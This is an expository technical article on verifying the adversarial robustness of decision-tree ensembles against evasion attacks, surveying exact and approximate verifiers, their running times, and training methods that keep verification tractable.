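# Robustness and resilience of tree-based classifiers under attack

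## Tree classifiers, attacks on them, and two meanings of resilience

A decision tree is a classifier that compares an input's features, one at a time, with fixed numbers. An input, or instance, is a list of feature values, written x. For a network connection, the features might be its duration, the number of packets and their average size. Each internal node holds one feature and one threshold. An instance goes left if its value for that feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise, and this repeats at each node until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds the prediction, which in a two-class problem is +1 or −1 (for example, "malicious" or "harmless"). A learning algorithm uses a training set of correctly labelled instances to choose the features and thresholds.

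A tree with two features is enough to show most of what follows. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, used this one:

- If x1 is at most 10, predict +1 when x2 is at most 5, and −1 otherwise.
- If x1 is above 10, predict +1 when x2 is at most 8, and −1 otherwise.

The instance (12, 7), with x1 = 12 and x2 = 7, goes right at the first node because 12 is above 10. The next node compares x2 with 8, and since 7 is at most 8, the prediction is +1. The instance (8, 6) goes left at the first node because 8 is at most 10. The next node on that side compares x2 with 5, and since 6 is above 5, the prediction is −1.

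The tree divides the plane into four rectangles and gives one constant answer in each. A change to an instance can affect the answer only if it moves the instance across a threshold. Proofs about trees rely heavily on this fact, because it reduces infinitely many possible inputs to a finite number of rectangles to check.

### From one tree to many

A single tree usually predicts too poorly to be worth deploying, so practitioners combine many trees into a tree ensemble. The two common methods differ in how they combine the trees' predictions.

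A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the training data, usually with a random choice of features at each node, and predicts the class that gets the most votes from the trees. Gradient boosting grows the trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The leaves of a boosted tree hold scores instead of classes. The ensemble adds the scores from the leaves that an instance reaches and predicts +1 if the total is above a cut-off, typically zero.

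The difference matters for an attacker. Suppose three trees put an instance in leaves with scores 0.4, 0.3 and −0.9. Two of the scores are positive, so a majority vote would give +1, but the three scores sum to −0.2, so the boosted ensemble predicts −1. An attacker has to flip enough trees to reverse a vote, but can sometimes reverse a sum by changing the output of one tree with large scores. A proof about a boosted ensemble must therefore account for the sizes of the scores as well as their signs.

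Like a single tree, both kinds of ensemble cut the input space into boxes with a constant answer in each, but they produce far more boxes. An instance reaches one leaf in every tree, and each reachable combination of leaves has its own box, so the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

### Where people use them, and who would want to fool them

Tree ensembles are mostly used on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes them as still strong and widely adopted in healthcare and finance. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared them with neural networks and foundation models (large models trained in advance for reuse on many tables) across 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) still describes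 tree ensembles as the strongest and most widely used option for detecting attacks in network traffic records.

Some of this work deals with deliberate attacks. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input at the time of use to cause a wrong prediction, without changing the classifier itself. For example, a malware writer can rewrite a file until the classifier labels it harmless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists published evasion attacks on classifiers for malware, malicious PDF files, Android apps, network intrusion and financial data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data to damage the resulting model.

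### The attacker set

A proof of robustness starts from an explicit assumption about what the attacker can do, because nobody can prove that a classifier withstands every conceivable change to its input. For example, if the attacker may replace a malicious file with a harmless one, the classifier will correctly label the new file harmless. The attacker set A(x) contains every input that the attacker could turn x into.

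Two choices of A(x) dominate the literature, and both take their names from ways of measuring distance:

- An L-infinity attacker may change every feature, each by at most some amount δ.
- An L0 attacker may change at most k features, each by any amount.

The L-infinity attacker can change every feature slightly, while the L0 attacker can change a few features by any amount. In the journal version of their paper, Calzavara and colleagues use a budgeted attacker that covers both. Each feature f has a cost c_f and an interval of permitted shifts, and the attacker has a budget b. The attacker picks any set of features whose costs add up to at most b and shifts each by an amount from its interval. If every feature has cost 1, unlimited intervals and a budget of k give the L0 attacker, while intervals from −δ to δ and a budget equal to the number of features give the L-infinity attacker. An interval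 from 0 to 0 means the attacker cannot change that feature.

Locked features are common in practice. Zaro trained intrusion detectors on 82 features of network flows (a flow is the record of one connection) and let the attacker alter only 42 of them, because attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine answers. Zaro bounded changes to those 42 features in the L-infinity norm on a logarithmic scale. The largest budget the study treats as realistic lets an attacker roughly double a typical feature. These choices are judgements about networks, and no theorem can supply them. If A(x) is badly chosen, a proof built on it is still valid, but it applies to a different attacker from the one the detector will face.

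### Stability and robustness

A classifier is stable on x if it gives every member of A(x) the same prediction as x. The example tree shows how much stability depends on the attacker. The table lists whether the tree is stable on each of three instances against each of three attackers, and gives a change that alters the prediction wherever one exists.

| Instance and prediction | Both features, each by at most 1 (L-infinity) | One feature, by at most 1 (budgeted) | One feature, by any amount (L0) |
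|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 7), +1 | stable | stable | unstable: (12, 9) |
| (8, 6), −1 | unstable: (8, 5) | unstable: (8, 5) | unstable: (8, 5) |
| (9.5, 8.5), −1 | unstable: (10.5, 7.5) | stable | unstable: (9.5, 5) |

In the third row, raising x1 to 10.5 sends the instance (9.5, 8.5) to the other side of the tree, but 8.5 is above the threshold for x2 there too, so the answer stays −1. Lowering x2 to 7.5 on its own also leaves the answer at −1. Only both changes together move the instance into a rectangle with the answer +1, and an attacker who can change only one feature cannot make both.

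If the attacker can set x2 to any value, as in the last column, this tree is unstable at every instance, not just the three in the table. Whatever x1 is, a small enough x2 gives +1 and a large enough x2 gives −1.

Stability alone is a poor goal, because a classifier that labels every input "harmless" is perfectly stable but useless. The property people want is robustness. A classifier is robust on x if its prediction on x is correct and it is stable on x. The example tree is stable on (12, 7) against the L-infinity attacker in the table, so it is robust there if the correct label is +1, but not if it is −1, because then it misclassifies the point even without an attack.

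A classifier's robustness score is the share of test instances on which it is robust. The score can never exceed accuracy, because a classifier is robust on an instance only if it classifies that instance correctly.

The added condition does not completely rule out the constant classifier, whose robustness and accuracy both equal the share of the test set in the class it always predicts. In Zaro's cleaned data, about 84% of the flows are harmless, so a detector that called every flow harmless would be robust on 84% of them and catch no attacks. Zaro reports the share of attack flows detected with the alarm threshold set for 1% false alarms, and the constant detector scores zero on that measure. Reports of robustness on unbalanced data therefore need to include the class shares.

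Robustness also covers only A(x). Zaro tested this by comparing detection of known attacks that an attacker had altered with detection of whole attack families that were absent from training. A random forest and a boosted ensemble built with XGBoost (a popular boosting library) each still caught about 99.7% of the altered attacks at the largest realistic budget. Against the unseen families, the random forest caught 76.2% on average and XGBoost 40.2%. Both results can hold because an altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new kind of attack can lie far from the known ones.

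### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an instance and an attacker set, and either certifies that the classifier is stable on that instance or raises an alarm. It is sound if it never certifies a classifier that is unstable on the instance, and complete if it never raises an alarm about one that is stable.

For the example tree and an attacker who can shift both features by up to 1, a crude verifier certifies an instance whenever no threshold in the tree lies within 1 of the instance's value for the matching feature. This verifier is sound because the attacker cannot send such an instance down a different branch anywhere in the tree. It is not complete, because it raises a false alarm for (12, 5), where the tree has a threshold of 5 for x2. The tree checks that threshold only when x1 is at most 10, and the attacker can lower x1 only to 11, so the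 tree is stable on (12, 5).

A verifier can be trivially sound by always raising the alarm, or trivially complete by certifying everything. Soundness is essential for security, and a sound verifier is more useful when it raises fewer false alarms. If a sound verifier certifies 70% of a test set, and all of those instances are correctly classified, then robustness on that test set is at least 70%.

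Searching for attacks has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It raises no false alarms, because any altered input it finds that fools the classifier is a real weakness. If it finds none, the classifier may be stable or the search may have been too weak. One of Zaro's searches tried only the two ends of each feature's permitted interval. An ensemble can have several thresholds inside that interval, and its answer can change in the middle and change back before the end, so this search can miss a weakness. Zaro therefore added a second search that tries values just below and just above the thresholds. At the largest realistic budget, this lowered detection by the random forest only from 99.8% to 99.7% and left detection by XGBoost at 99.7%.

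Both of those searches move one feature at a time, so they could miss an attack like the one on (9.5, 8.5), which needs two moves at once. Zaro therefore also posed the attack as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver for such problems can prove that no successful attack exists, which an ordinary search cannot do. This exact search confirmed the ensembles' scores.

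So in this case the attacks that needed little computation had missed very little. The result covers only two kinds of model on one kind of data, and the record elsewhere is worse. NIST notes that researchers have a history of testing defences against relatively weak attackers, and that stronger attacks later broke those defences.

The main reason to use a verifier that is sound but incomplete is computation time. Calzavara and colleagues note that deciding robustness for a tree ensemble is NP-hard even at a single instance, so no known method is fast in every case. Exact answers can often be computed for one model and one test set, as Zaro's were. For larger ensembles, or for questions about whole regions of the input space, a verifier that can raise false alarms may be the only kind that finishes.

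### Two meanings of "resilience"

In engineering and security, resilience nearly always includes recovery. NIST keeps a glossary that collects the definitions from its own publications. One widely reused entry defines resilience as the ability to prepare for and adapt to changing conditions and to "withstand and recover rapidly from disruption". Another describes a system that keeps operating under attack, perhaps in a degraded state, and rapidly restores its essential functions after a successful attack, which implies that some attacks will succeed. The glossary's first entry mentions only maintaining required capability in the face of adversity, but most of the others include recovery.

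Other official texts give similar definitions. NIST's *cyber resiliency* entry lists the abilities to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (June 2026), an international standard on resilience concepts, refers to capabilities to "avoid, withstand, and recover from adversity". For AI systems, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". It uses the term a little loosely, because the same passage also calls a system resilient if it can withstand such events. NIST is now revising the framework that contains this definition.

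The literature on verifying trees uses "resilience" differently. Calzavara and colleagues call a classifier resilient on a test instance if it is robust there and also stable on the nearby instances that might have been sampled in its place. This definition extends robustness to more inputs, but it does not cover recovery from a successful attack, because it concerns one fixed classifier.

A system can have either property without the other. Assuming that −1 was the right answer, the example tree gives the wrong one whenever an attacker changes (8, 6) to (8, 5), and it will keep doing so for as long as it is in use. The tree cannot recover by itself, so someone has to notice the error, train a replacement and check that the replacement is good enough. A company that did all this every night could have excellent recovery even if its classifier were stable almost nowhere. Another company could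 have a proof of resilience for its classifier on every test instance but no plan for an attacker who does something outside A(x).

The tree-verification property falls under "withstand" in the standards' vocabulary. From here on, "resilience" refers only to this narrower property, and "recovery" means a return to acceptable performance after a successful attack. The one exception is "adversarial resilience", which Dai and colleagues defined in 2024 to require recovery from a new attack within a set time.

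## Proving that a boosted ensemble resists attack at one input

Robustness and resilience both require stability, so a proof of either one begins with a single instance and a single attacker set.

The proof is easy for a single tree. The comparisons on the path from the root to a leaf define a box, the set of instances that reach that leaf. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures how far an instance must move to enter each box with a different prediction. The smallest of these distances is the attack distance, the least change that alters the prediction. Against an L-infinity attacker, the distance to a box is the largest change required in any one feature.

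The two-feature tree from earlier predicts −1 for the instance (9.5, 8.5). An instance reaches one +1 leaf if x1 is at most 10 and x2 is at most 5, so x2 would have to fall by 3.5. It reaches the other +1 leaf if x1 is above 10 and x2 is at most 8, so x2 would have to fall by 0.5 and x1 would have to rise by slightly more than 0.5. The attack distance is therefore 0.5. The time needed for this check grows in proportion to the size of the tree (linear time), so even a very large tree takes almost no time to check.

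### Why an ensemble is harder

An attacker who wants to change a boosted ensemble's total score cannot pick a leaf in each tree independently, because a single input has to satisfy the conditions of all of them. Two trees with one feature are enough to show the effect:

- Tree 1 gives 1.2 when x is at most 5, and −1 when x is above 5.
- Tree 2 gives −1 when x is at most 4, and 1.5 when x is above 4.

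At x = 4.5 the scores are 1.2 and 1.5, which sum to 2.7, so the ensemble predicts +1. Suppose the attacker can shift x by up to 1, to anywhere from 3.5 to 5.5. Each tree has a −1 leaf within that range. A quick verifier that adds up each tree's worst score gets −2 and flags the input as possibly vulnerable.

The alarm is false because tree 1 gives −1 only when x is above 5 and tree 2 gives −1 only when x is at most 4, so they can't both give −1 for the same x. The attacker can reach only the totals 0.2 (for x up to 4), 2.7 (between 4 and 5) and 0.5 (above 5). All three are positive, so the ensemble is stable on this instance.

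There are only four combinations of leaves here, so we can quickly see that one of them is impossible. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has about 10^90 combinations, which is too many to check one by one.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016) that the problem is NP-complete. A method that solved it quickly for every ensemble could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into an ensemble. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the task is to set each letter to true or false so that every clause holds.

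Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true when its value is above 0.5. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests the clause's three features. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false, and the leaf at its end holds minus the number of clauses. Every other leaf holds 1. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13, while an input that breaks one or more scores at most −13 + 12 = −1. So anyone who finds an input with a positive score has found a way to satisfy every clause.

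The trees in this construction have only four leaves each, so the difficulty comes entirely from making one input satisfy many trees at once. The result is about the worst case, though, and ensembles learned from real data may be much easier, as Kantchelian and colleagues themselves pointed out.

### The mixed-integer program

In the same paper, Kantchelian and colleagues find the nearest attack exactly by writing the search as a mixed-integer program and running a general-purpose solver on it.

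The program has one yes-or-no variable for each distinct comparison in the ensemble. In the two-tree example, p4 is 1 if the altered x is at most 4, and p5 is 1 if it is at most 5. There is also one variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the altered instance lands in that leaf and 0 if it does not. Three kinds of constraint tie the variables together:

- The comparisons must agree with one another. A number that is at most 4 is also at most 5, so p4 ≤ p5.
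- Each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and it must be the leaf that the comparisons lead to. The 1.2 leaf of tree 1 is active when p5 = 1, and the −1 leaf of tree 2 is active when p4 = 1.
- The prediction must change. The total score has to be zero or less, which works out as 0.5 + 2.2·p5 − 2.5·p4 ≤ 0.

The objective is to make the distance from the original instance as small as possible. That distance is also a weighted sum of the comparison variables, because only the interval in which x lands matters. For x = 4.5 it is 0.5 − 0.5·p5 + 0.5·p4, which is 0 if x stays between 4 and 5, and 0.5 if x has to leave that interval on either side. (Leaving it upwards really takes slightly more than 0.5. Kantchelian and colleagues handle such cases by adding a guard value of 0.0001.)

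The first constraint rules out p4 = 1 and p5 = 0, which would give a total of −2. The other three settings give 0.2, 2.7 and 0.5. The program therefore has no solution, which proves stability. Because the program did not limit the attacker to a shift of 1, the proof also shows that this small ensemble predicts +1 for every x.

For an L-infinity attacker with many features, the program needs one more variable, b, which must be at least as large as the shift in each feature, and the solver minimises b. Other objectives handle an L0 attacker and can give each feature a different weight. Extra constraints can exclude impossible inputs, such as a record that belongs to two mutually exclusive categories. This flexibility is an advantage on tabular data, where a realistic set of perturbed inputs is rarely a plain cube.

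When the solver finishes, the answer is sound and complete, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Kantchelian and colleagues used it to compare several kinds of classifier on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. Their boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and their random forest of 80 trees misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, about as few as a neural network did. Yet smaller changes were enough to fool these two than to fool any other model, under every measure of distance tested.

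The solver does not always finish. Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a boosted ensemble on attacks against itself to harden it, and the solver was still running on that model after a day on a six-core machine.

### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues give up exactness for speed but keep the answer sound. They draw a graph with one node for every leaf that the attacker can reach, and join two nodes with an edge if the boxes of those leaves overlap. In the two-tree example, the attacker can reach all four leaves, and the graph has three edges because the two −1 leaves do not overlap.

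A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. Chen and colleagues proved that a clique with one leaf from each tree always corresponds to an input that the attacker can produce. This holds because each leaf covers a box of inputs, and boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common point. Along each feature a box is an interval, and if every pair of intervals overlaps, the highest lower end lies below the lowest upper end, so some value belongs to all of them. Picking such a value for each feature gives a point in every box. Other shapes do not always have this property. Three discs, for example, can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

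Verification then means finding the clique with the lowest total score. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that the time needed grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. So the problem is tractable if the ensemble has only a few trees, or if the data has only a few features. Most practical ensembles have too many of both, and for them the paper offers a bound that improves in levels:

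1. Split the trees into small groups, say pairs.
2. Within each group, list every compatible combination of leaves, and treat each combination as one leaf of a merged tree, with the shared box and the summed score.
3. Add up the lowest score from each merged tree. If the result is positive, the ensemble is stable on this instance.
4. If it is not, merge the merged trees and try again.

In the two-tree example, the bound before merging is −2, which is too pessimistic, and merging the two trees gives the exact answer, 0.2. With four trees, one round of merging leaves two trees whose worst leaves may still be incompatible, so a false alarm remains possible until the second round.

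The bound is sound after any round, because skipping a compatibility check can only add combinations that the attacker does not actually have. It is complete only after the last round, which can take exponential time. Chen and colleagues turn these yes-or-no checks into a lower bound on the attack distance by repeating them at ten radii, halving the interval each time. No attack exists within the resulting radius.

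The paper's best-known result is a speed-up of about 3,000 times over the mixed-integer program. It comes from one dataset, HIGGS (particle physics), where the program took 68 minutes per instance on average and the clique method took 1.29 seconds. The program found the exact attack distance, while the clique method certified a radius 79% as large. On the other eight datasets in the comparison, the reported speed-ups ranged from 3.4 to 117 times, and the certified radius ranged from 66% to nearly 100% of the exact distance.

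Chen and colleagues also tried a shortcut, letting the program's yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This is also sound, but on HIGGS it still took 50 minutes and certified only about an eighth of the exact distance. The gain came from using the geometry of boxes, which a general-purpose solver does not use.

### Abstract interpretation

Software engineers have long used abstract interpretation to prove facts about programs without running them on every input. They run the program once on a description of many inputs, which gives a set containing every outcome those inputs can produce and possibly some they can't. In *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Ranzato and Zanella (2020) used this method to build silva, a verifier for tree ensembles.

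The description is a box, and for an L-infinity attacker the starting box is exactly the attacker set. In the two-tree example, the box runs from 3.5 to 5.5. On that box, tree 1's output lies between −1 and 1.2 and tree 2's between −1 and 1.5, so the total lies between −2 and 2.7. Both predictions look possible, so robustness is neither proved nor disproved yet.

Silva then splits the box along the leaves of tree 1. On the part above 5, tree 1 gives −1 and tree 2 gives 1.5, a total of 0.5. On the part up to 5, tree 1 gives 1.2 and tree 2 gives at least −1, so the total is at least 0.2. Both parts are safe after a single split, so Silva does not need to split the lower part again at tree 2's threshold. The method saves work by refining only the boxes that are still in doubt.

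Once silva has gone through every tree, each remaining box lies in one leaf per tree, and its score is exact. The method is therefore both sound and complete if a box describes the attacker set exactly. An L0 attacker's set is not a box, so drawing a box around it would bring back false alarms. When the ensemble is unstable, silva returns a box of successful attacks instead of a single attack, which is also useful for mapping where the ensemble is unstable.

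Ranzato and Zanella tested silva on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an attacker who may change the brightness of every pixel by up to 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a boosted ensemble of 100 trees with depth 10, silva checked all the images in 147 seconds, compared with 974 for an earlier tool, VoTE. The ensemble was robust on 93.0% of the images. Silva is a complete verifier but may not finish on larger ensembles, so they set a time limit for each image and reported the undecided ones as a margin of error, such as 92.2% plus or minus 0.4 points for 150 trees. The attacker in these tests was weak, and larger pixel changes can reach more leaves, which gives the verifier more combinations to check.

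### Veritas

The clique method is limited in practice because each round of merging takes far more time and memory than the one before. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, give an example from a forest-cover dataset, where two rounds took 0.43 seconds on average, three took 11 seconds, and the fourth ran out of memory. A user with a five-second limit therefore could not use the time left after two rounds to improve the result.

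Their own tool, Veritas, builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it takes the sum of the leaves chosen so far and adds the lowest score that the remaining trees could contribute, counting only leaves that overlap with the choices already made. This total may underestimate the lowest score that any completion of the combination can reach, but it never overestimates it. Veritas always extends the partial combination with the lowest total. This strategy is called A* search, and it is also used to find shortest routes on maps.

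In the two-tree example the search begins with no leaves chosen and a total of −2. It then extends this to the two leaves of tree 1:

- If x is at most 5, tree 1 gives 1.2 and tree 2 could still give −1, for a total of 0.2.
- If x is above 5, tree 1 gives −1 and only the 1.5 leaf of tree 2 overlaps, for a total of 0.5.

The lowest total is now 0.2. No input in the range can score less than that, so the ensemble is stable. Veritas proves this before choosing any leaf in tree 2.

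The lowest total is a sound bound whenever the user stops the search, and the search is complete if it has enough time and memory. A second version of the search gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, so it reaches full combinations sooner. Each full combination corresponds to a concrete input. If that input's score has the wrong sign, it is an attack, and the ensemble is not robust at the original input. The clique method produces such an input only if it runs to the end.

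Devos and colleagues compared the three approaches on boosted ensembles with the same numbers and depths of trees as Chen and colleagues used. The table shows the average time per instance and, for the two methods that return a lower bound, that bound as a share of the exact attack distance.

| Dataset | Mixed-integer program | Clique method | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 37.3 s | 2.88 s, 56.9% | 0.505 s, 99.2% |
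| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 0.253 s, 86.8% | 6.47 s, 90.8% |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 2.87 s, 46.3% | 1.45 s, 88.1% |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s, 90% | 0.33 s, 99.5% |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 4.26 s, 83.5% | 2.21 s, 85.5% |
| webspam | 36.2 s | 1.17 s, 68.5% | 1.34 s, 94.7% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.66 s | 0.0707 s, 91.7% | 1.6 s, 95.1% |

Of the two approximate methods, Veritas certified the larger radius on all seven datasets and was faster on four. Its worst-case running time is no better than the clique method's, so its advantage comes from the order in which it searches.

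The times in the mixed-integer program's column are perhaps the more surprising. In 2019 the program had taken 355 seconds per instance on covtype and 1,150 seconds on Fashion-MNIST. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different hardware and learning rates, but Devos and colleagues also note that the program runs better with a modern solver than earlier papers had reported. On the last dataset, with an ensemble of 1,000 trees, the exact program even beat Veritas, and they could not explain why. The 3,000-fold speed-up is therefore best read as specific to the 2019 experiments.

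A solver for mixed-integer programs also produces bounds while it runs, so in principle a user could stop it early too. Devos and colleagues found that stopping each run as soon as its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes out of a total of 114 hours, because the bounds stayed loose until just before the end.

### More than two classes

The methods above assume two classes. With more than two, the ensemble computes a total score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The usual approach is to compare classes in pairs. The difference between two classes' scores behaves like a two-class ensemble, so any of these methods can handle it.

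To prove that a prediction is stable, it is enough to check each rival class separately and take the smallest attack distance, because the prediction changes exactly when some other class scores higher than the current one. This method fails when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, because the target class must then outscore all the others on the same input. A malware writer, for example, needs the classifier to answer "harmless" and gains nothing if it confuses one malware family with another.

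Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, proved that the pairwise checks cannot answer this question. Their counter-example is a forest of three trees that sorts people into classes 0, 1 and 2 by age, height and body mass index (BMI). A person aged 32 with height 175 and BMI 20 gets the scores 15, 6 and 18, so class 0 beats class 1 but class 2 wins. If the height is 201 instead, the scores are 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2 but class 1 wins. Each pairwise check therefore succeeds, but the forest never predicts class 0, because class 0 beats class 1 only for heights below 200 and beats class 2 only for heights of 200 or more.

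The pairwise method can err only by failing to rule out a targeted attack that is impossible. If there is a rival that the target class cannot beat anywhere in the attacker set, the attack is impossible, and the method correctly rules it out. If the target class can beat each rival somewhere in the set, an attack may or may not exist. A verifier that raises an alarm in that case is sound but incomplete.

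Devos and colleagues ran the pairwise method on six real datasets. In 7% to 30% of cases for boosted ensembles and 9% to 27% for random forests, every pairwise check succeeded but none of the inputs found was an actual attack. They call these results incorrect in their abstract, which is a little strong, because in many of these cases an attack did exist and the method had just failed to produce it. The cases where no attack existed, and an alarm would have been false, reached 16% for boosted ensembles and 21% for random forests. Both figures come from a dataset of printed letters with 26 classes.

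The remedy is an extension of Veritas that tracks all the class scores in one search and compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes. For boosted ensembles it was much slower than the pairwise checks, taking 0.15 to 0.84 seconds per case on the real datasets against 0.02 seconds or less. A boosted model has a separate set of trees for every class, and the new search has to consider all of them at once. A random forest uses the same trees for every class, and the new search was sometimes faster than the pairwise checks on these models. Devos and colleagues kept the ensembles small, with at most 20 trees per class in the boosted models, so that no search would time out.

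### How long verification takes now

Several methods were intended to replace the program from 2016, but Devos and colleagues described it in 2024 as still the most widely used approach. They found that the main exact alternative, which translates the trees into logical formulas for an automated theorem prover, tends to be slower.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how long verification takes. They trained ensembles with eight methods on six datasets, including credit records, malware data and card fraud, and verified them with the 2016 program and the open-source solver SCIP on a single processor core. They considered L-infinity attacks, with the radius for each dataset set so that attacks succeed on roughly 10% of the instances that an ordinary random forest classifies correctly. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000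 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. Within one dataset, the slowest model typically took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest.

Gerlach and colleagues varied random forests from 5 to 125 trees and from depth 3 to 9, and found that verification time grew exponentially, or close to it, with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth of the trees cut the time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

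Most of the random forests also took about ten times as long to verify as the boosted ensembles. Gerlach and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the forests and the boosted ensembles differed in depth and number of trees, which weakens the evidence that boosted trees are inherently easier to verify. They believe that size alone cannot explain the difference in verification time, but they do not identify the cause.

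In Ranzato and Zanella's results, neither boosted ensembles nor random forests of the same size were always faster to check. On the whole MNIST test set, silva took 1 second to check a boosted ensemble of 75 trees with depth 5 and 8,289 seconds to check a random forest of the same size. But on Sensorless, a dataset of electrical measurements from motors, it took 1,031 seconds for a boosted ensemble of 30 trees with depth 5 and 20 seconds for a forest of that size.

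In both cases, the ensemble that was faster to verify was also more robust. This may be because a box in which one class leads by a wide margin needs little splitting. But Gerlach and colleagues found that the least robust boosted models were among the fastest to verify. Nobody can yet predict from the type of ensemble alone how long a proof will take.

Some instances also take far longer than the average. For a boosted ensemble of 25 trees with depth 7 on Sensorless, silva needed 0.82 seconds per instance on average but about 23 minutes for the hardest one. Anyone who promises a proof for every instance has to allow enough time for such cases.

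Verification time also affects training, because a developer tuning a model for robustness has to verify many candidate models, not just the final one. Gerlach and colleagues found that the quickest robust training methods for forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. One response is to build faster verifiers. Another is to restrict the ensemble during training so that the hard combinations never arise, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues do in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*.

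## Training boosted trees so that robustness is quick to prove

An ensemble is hard to verify because a single input has to satisfy the conditions of many trees at once. Developers who train their own model can avoid much of this difficulty. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) proposed "verifiable learning", which means training only models from a restricted class that has a fast and exact verifier.

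People who work on neural networks also restrict their models to make them easier to verify. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a large gap between the networks that people can fully verify and the ones they deploy, except in fields such as avionics, where designers deliberately keep models small and structured. Other researchers have trained networks with sparse weights so that solvers finish sooner, but Calzavara and colleagues point out that this work shows a speed-up only in experiments. Their own restriction on trees provably makes verification easier.

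### Keeping thresholds apart

Let k be the most that the attacker can change any one feature. An ensemble is large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. Thresholds within a single tree can be any distance apart.

An example shows why the distance between thresholds matters. Suppose three trees test the same feature, with thresholds at 10, 12 and 17, and the attacker can shift the feature by up to 2. If an instance has the value 11, the attacker can change it to any value from 9 to 13. The attacker can lower it past the first threshold or raise it past the second, but no single value does both. Suppose each move makes one tree vote wrongly, and the third tree always votes correctly. The ensemble is then robust on this instance even though two of its trees are not.

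The thresholds at 12 and 17 are 5 apart, which is more than 2k = 4, so they cannot conflict in this way. From 14 the attacker can cross only the threshold at 12, from 16 only the one at 17, and from 15 neither. In general, an attacker can cross thresholds in two trees only from a value within k of both, which requires the thresholds to be at most 2k apart. In a large-spread ensemble, changing a feature can therefore affect at most one tree.

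Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. The only limit is that the combined change must fit the attacker's budget.

An L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount, so no gap is wide enough. Against this attacker, the definition means that no two trees may test the same feature.

### When the trees vote

A small example shows how the verifiers work. The ensemble has three trees, k is 3, and the instance (13, 6, 9) has the correct label +1.

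- Tree 1 gives −0.5 when x1 is at most 10, and 0.5 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −0.4 when x2 is at most 4, −0.2 when x2 is above 4 but at most 5, and 0.4 when x2 is above 5.
- Tree 3 gives 0.1 when x2 is above 12. Otherwise it gives −0.2 when x3 is at most 7, and 0.5 when x3 is above 7.

Trees 2 and 3 both test x2, but their nearest thresholds, 5 and 12, are 7 apart, which is more than 2k = 6. The ensemble is therefore large-spread. Without an attack the trees give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The attacker can reach four other leaves:

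| Tree | Smallest change | Size of change | New score | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 from 13 to 10 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | x2 from 6 to 5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | x2 from 6 to 4 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | x3 from 9 to 7 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose first that the trees vote, so that only the sign of each score counts. The 2023 verifier finds the smallest change that makes each tree vote wrongly. In this example, the changes are 3 for tree 1, 1 for tree 2 and 2 for tree 3. A tree that already votes wrongly needs a change of 0. If the attacker can make only a minority of the trees vote wrongly, the ensemble is robust on this instance. Otherwise the verifier sorts the changes by size and selects the smallest ones, taking just enough to make a majority. Here it selects the changes for trees 2 and 3.

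An L-infinity attacker has a separate allowance for each feature, so only the largest change counts, which is 2. An L1 attacker may change every feature as long as the changes add up to at most k, so the total that counts is 1 + 2 = 3. These changes are within both attackers' limits, so the voting ensemble is not robust on the instance.

For an ensemble with m trees and N nodes in total, the running time grows no faster than N + m log m. The method is exact for every norm, because all votes count equally and an attacker can do no better than to flip the trees that need the smallest perturbations.

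Training such an ensemble is harder. One approach is to train an ordinary random forest and keep only trees that are compatible with one another, but Calzavara and colleagues proved that finding a compatible subset of a given size is NP-hard. In their preliminary experiments, every pair of trees was incompatible because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds.

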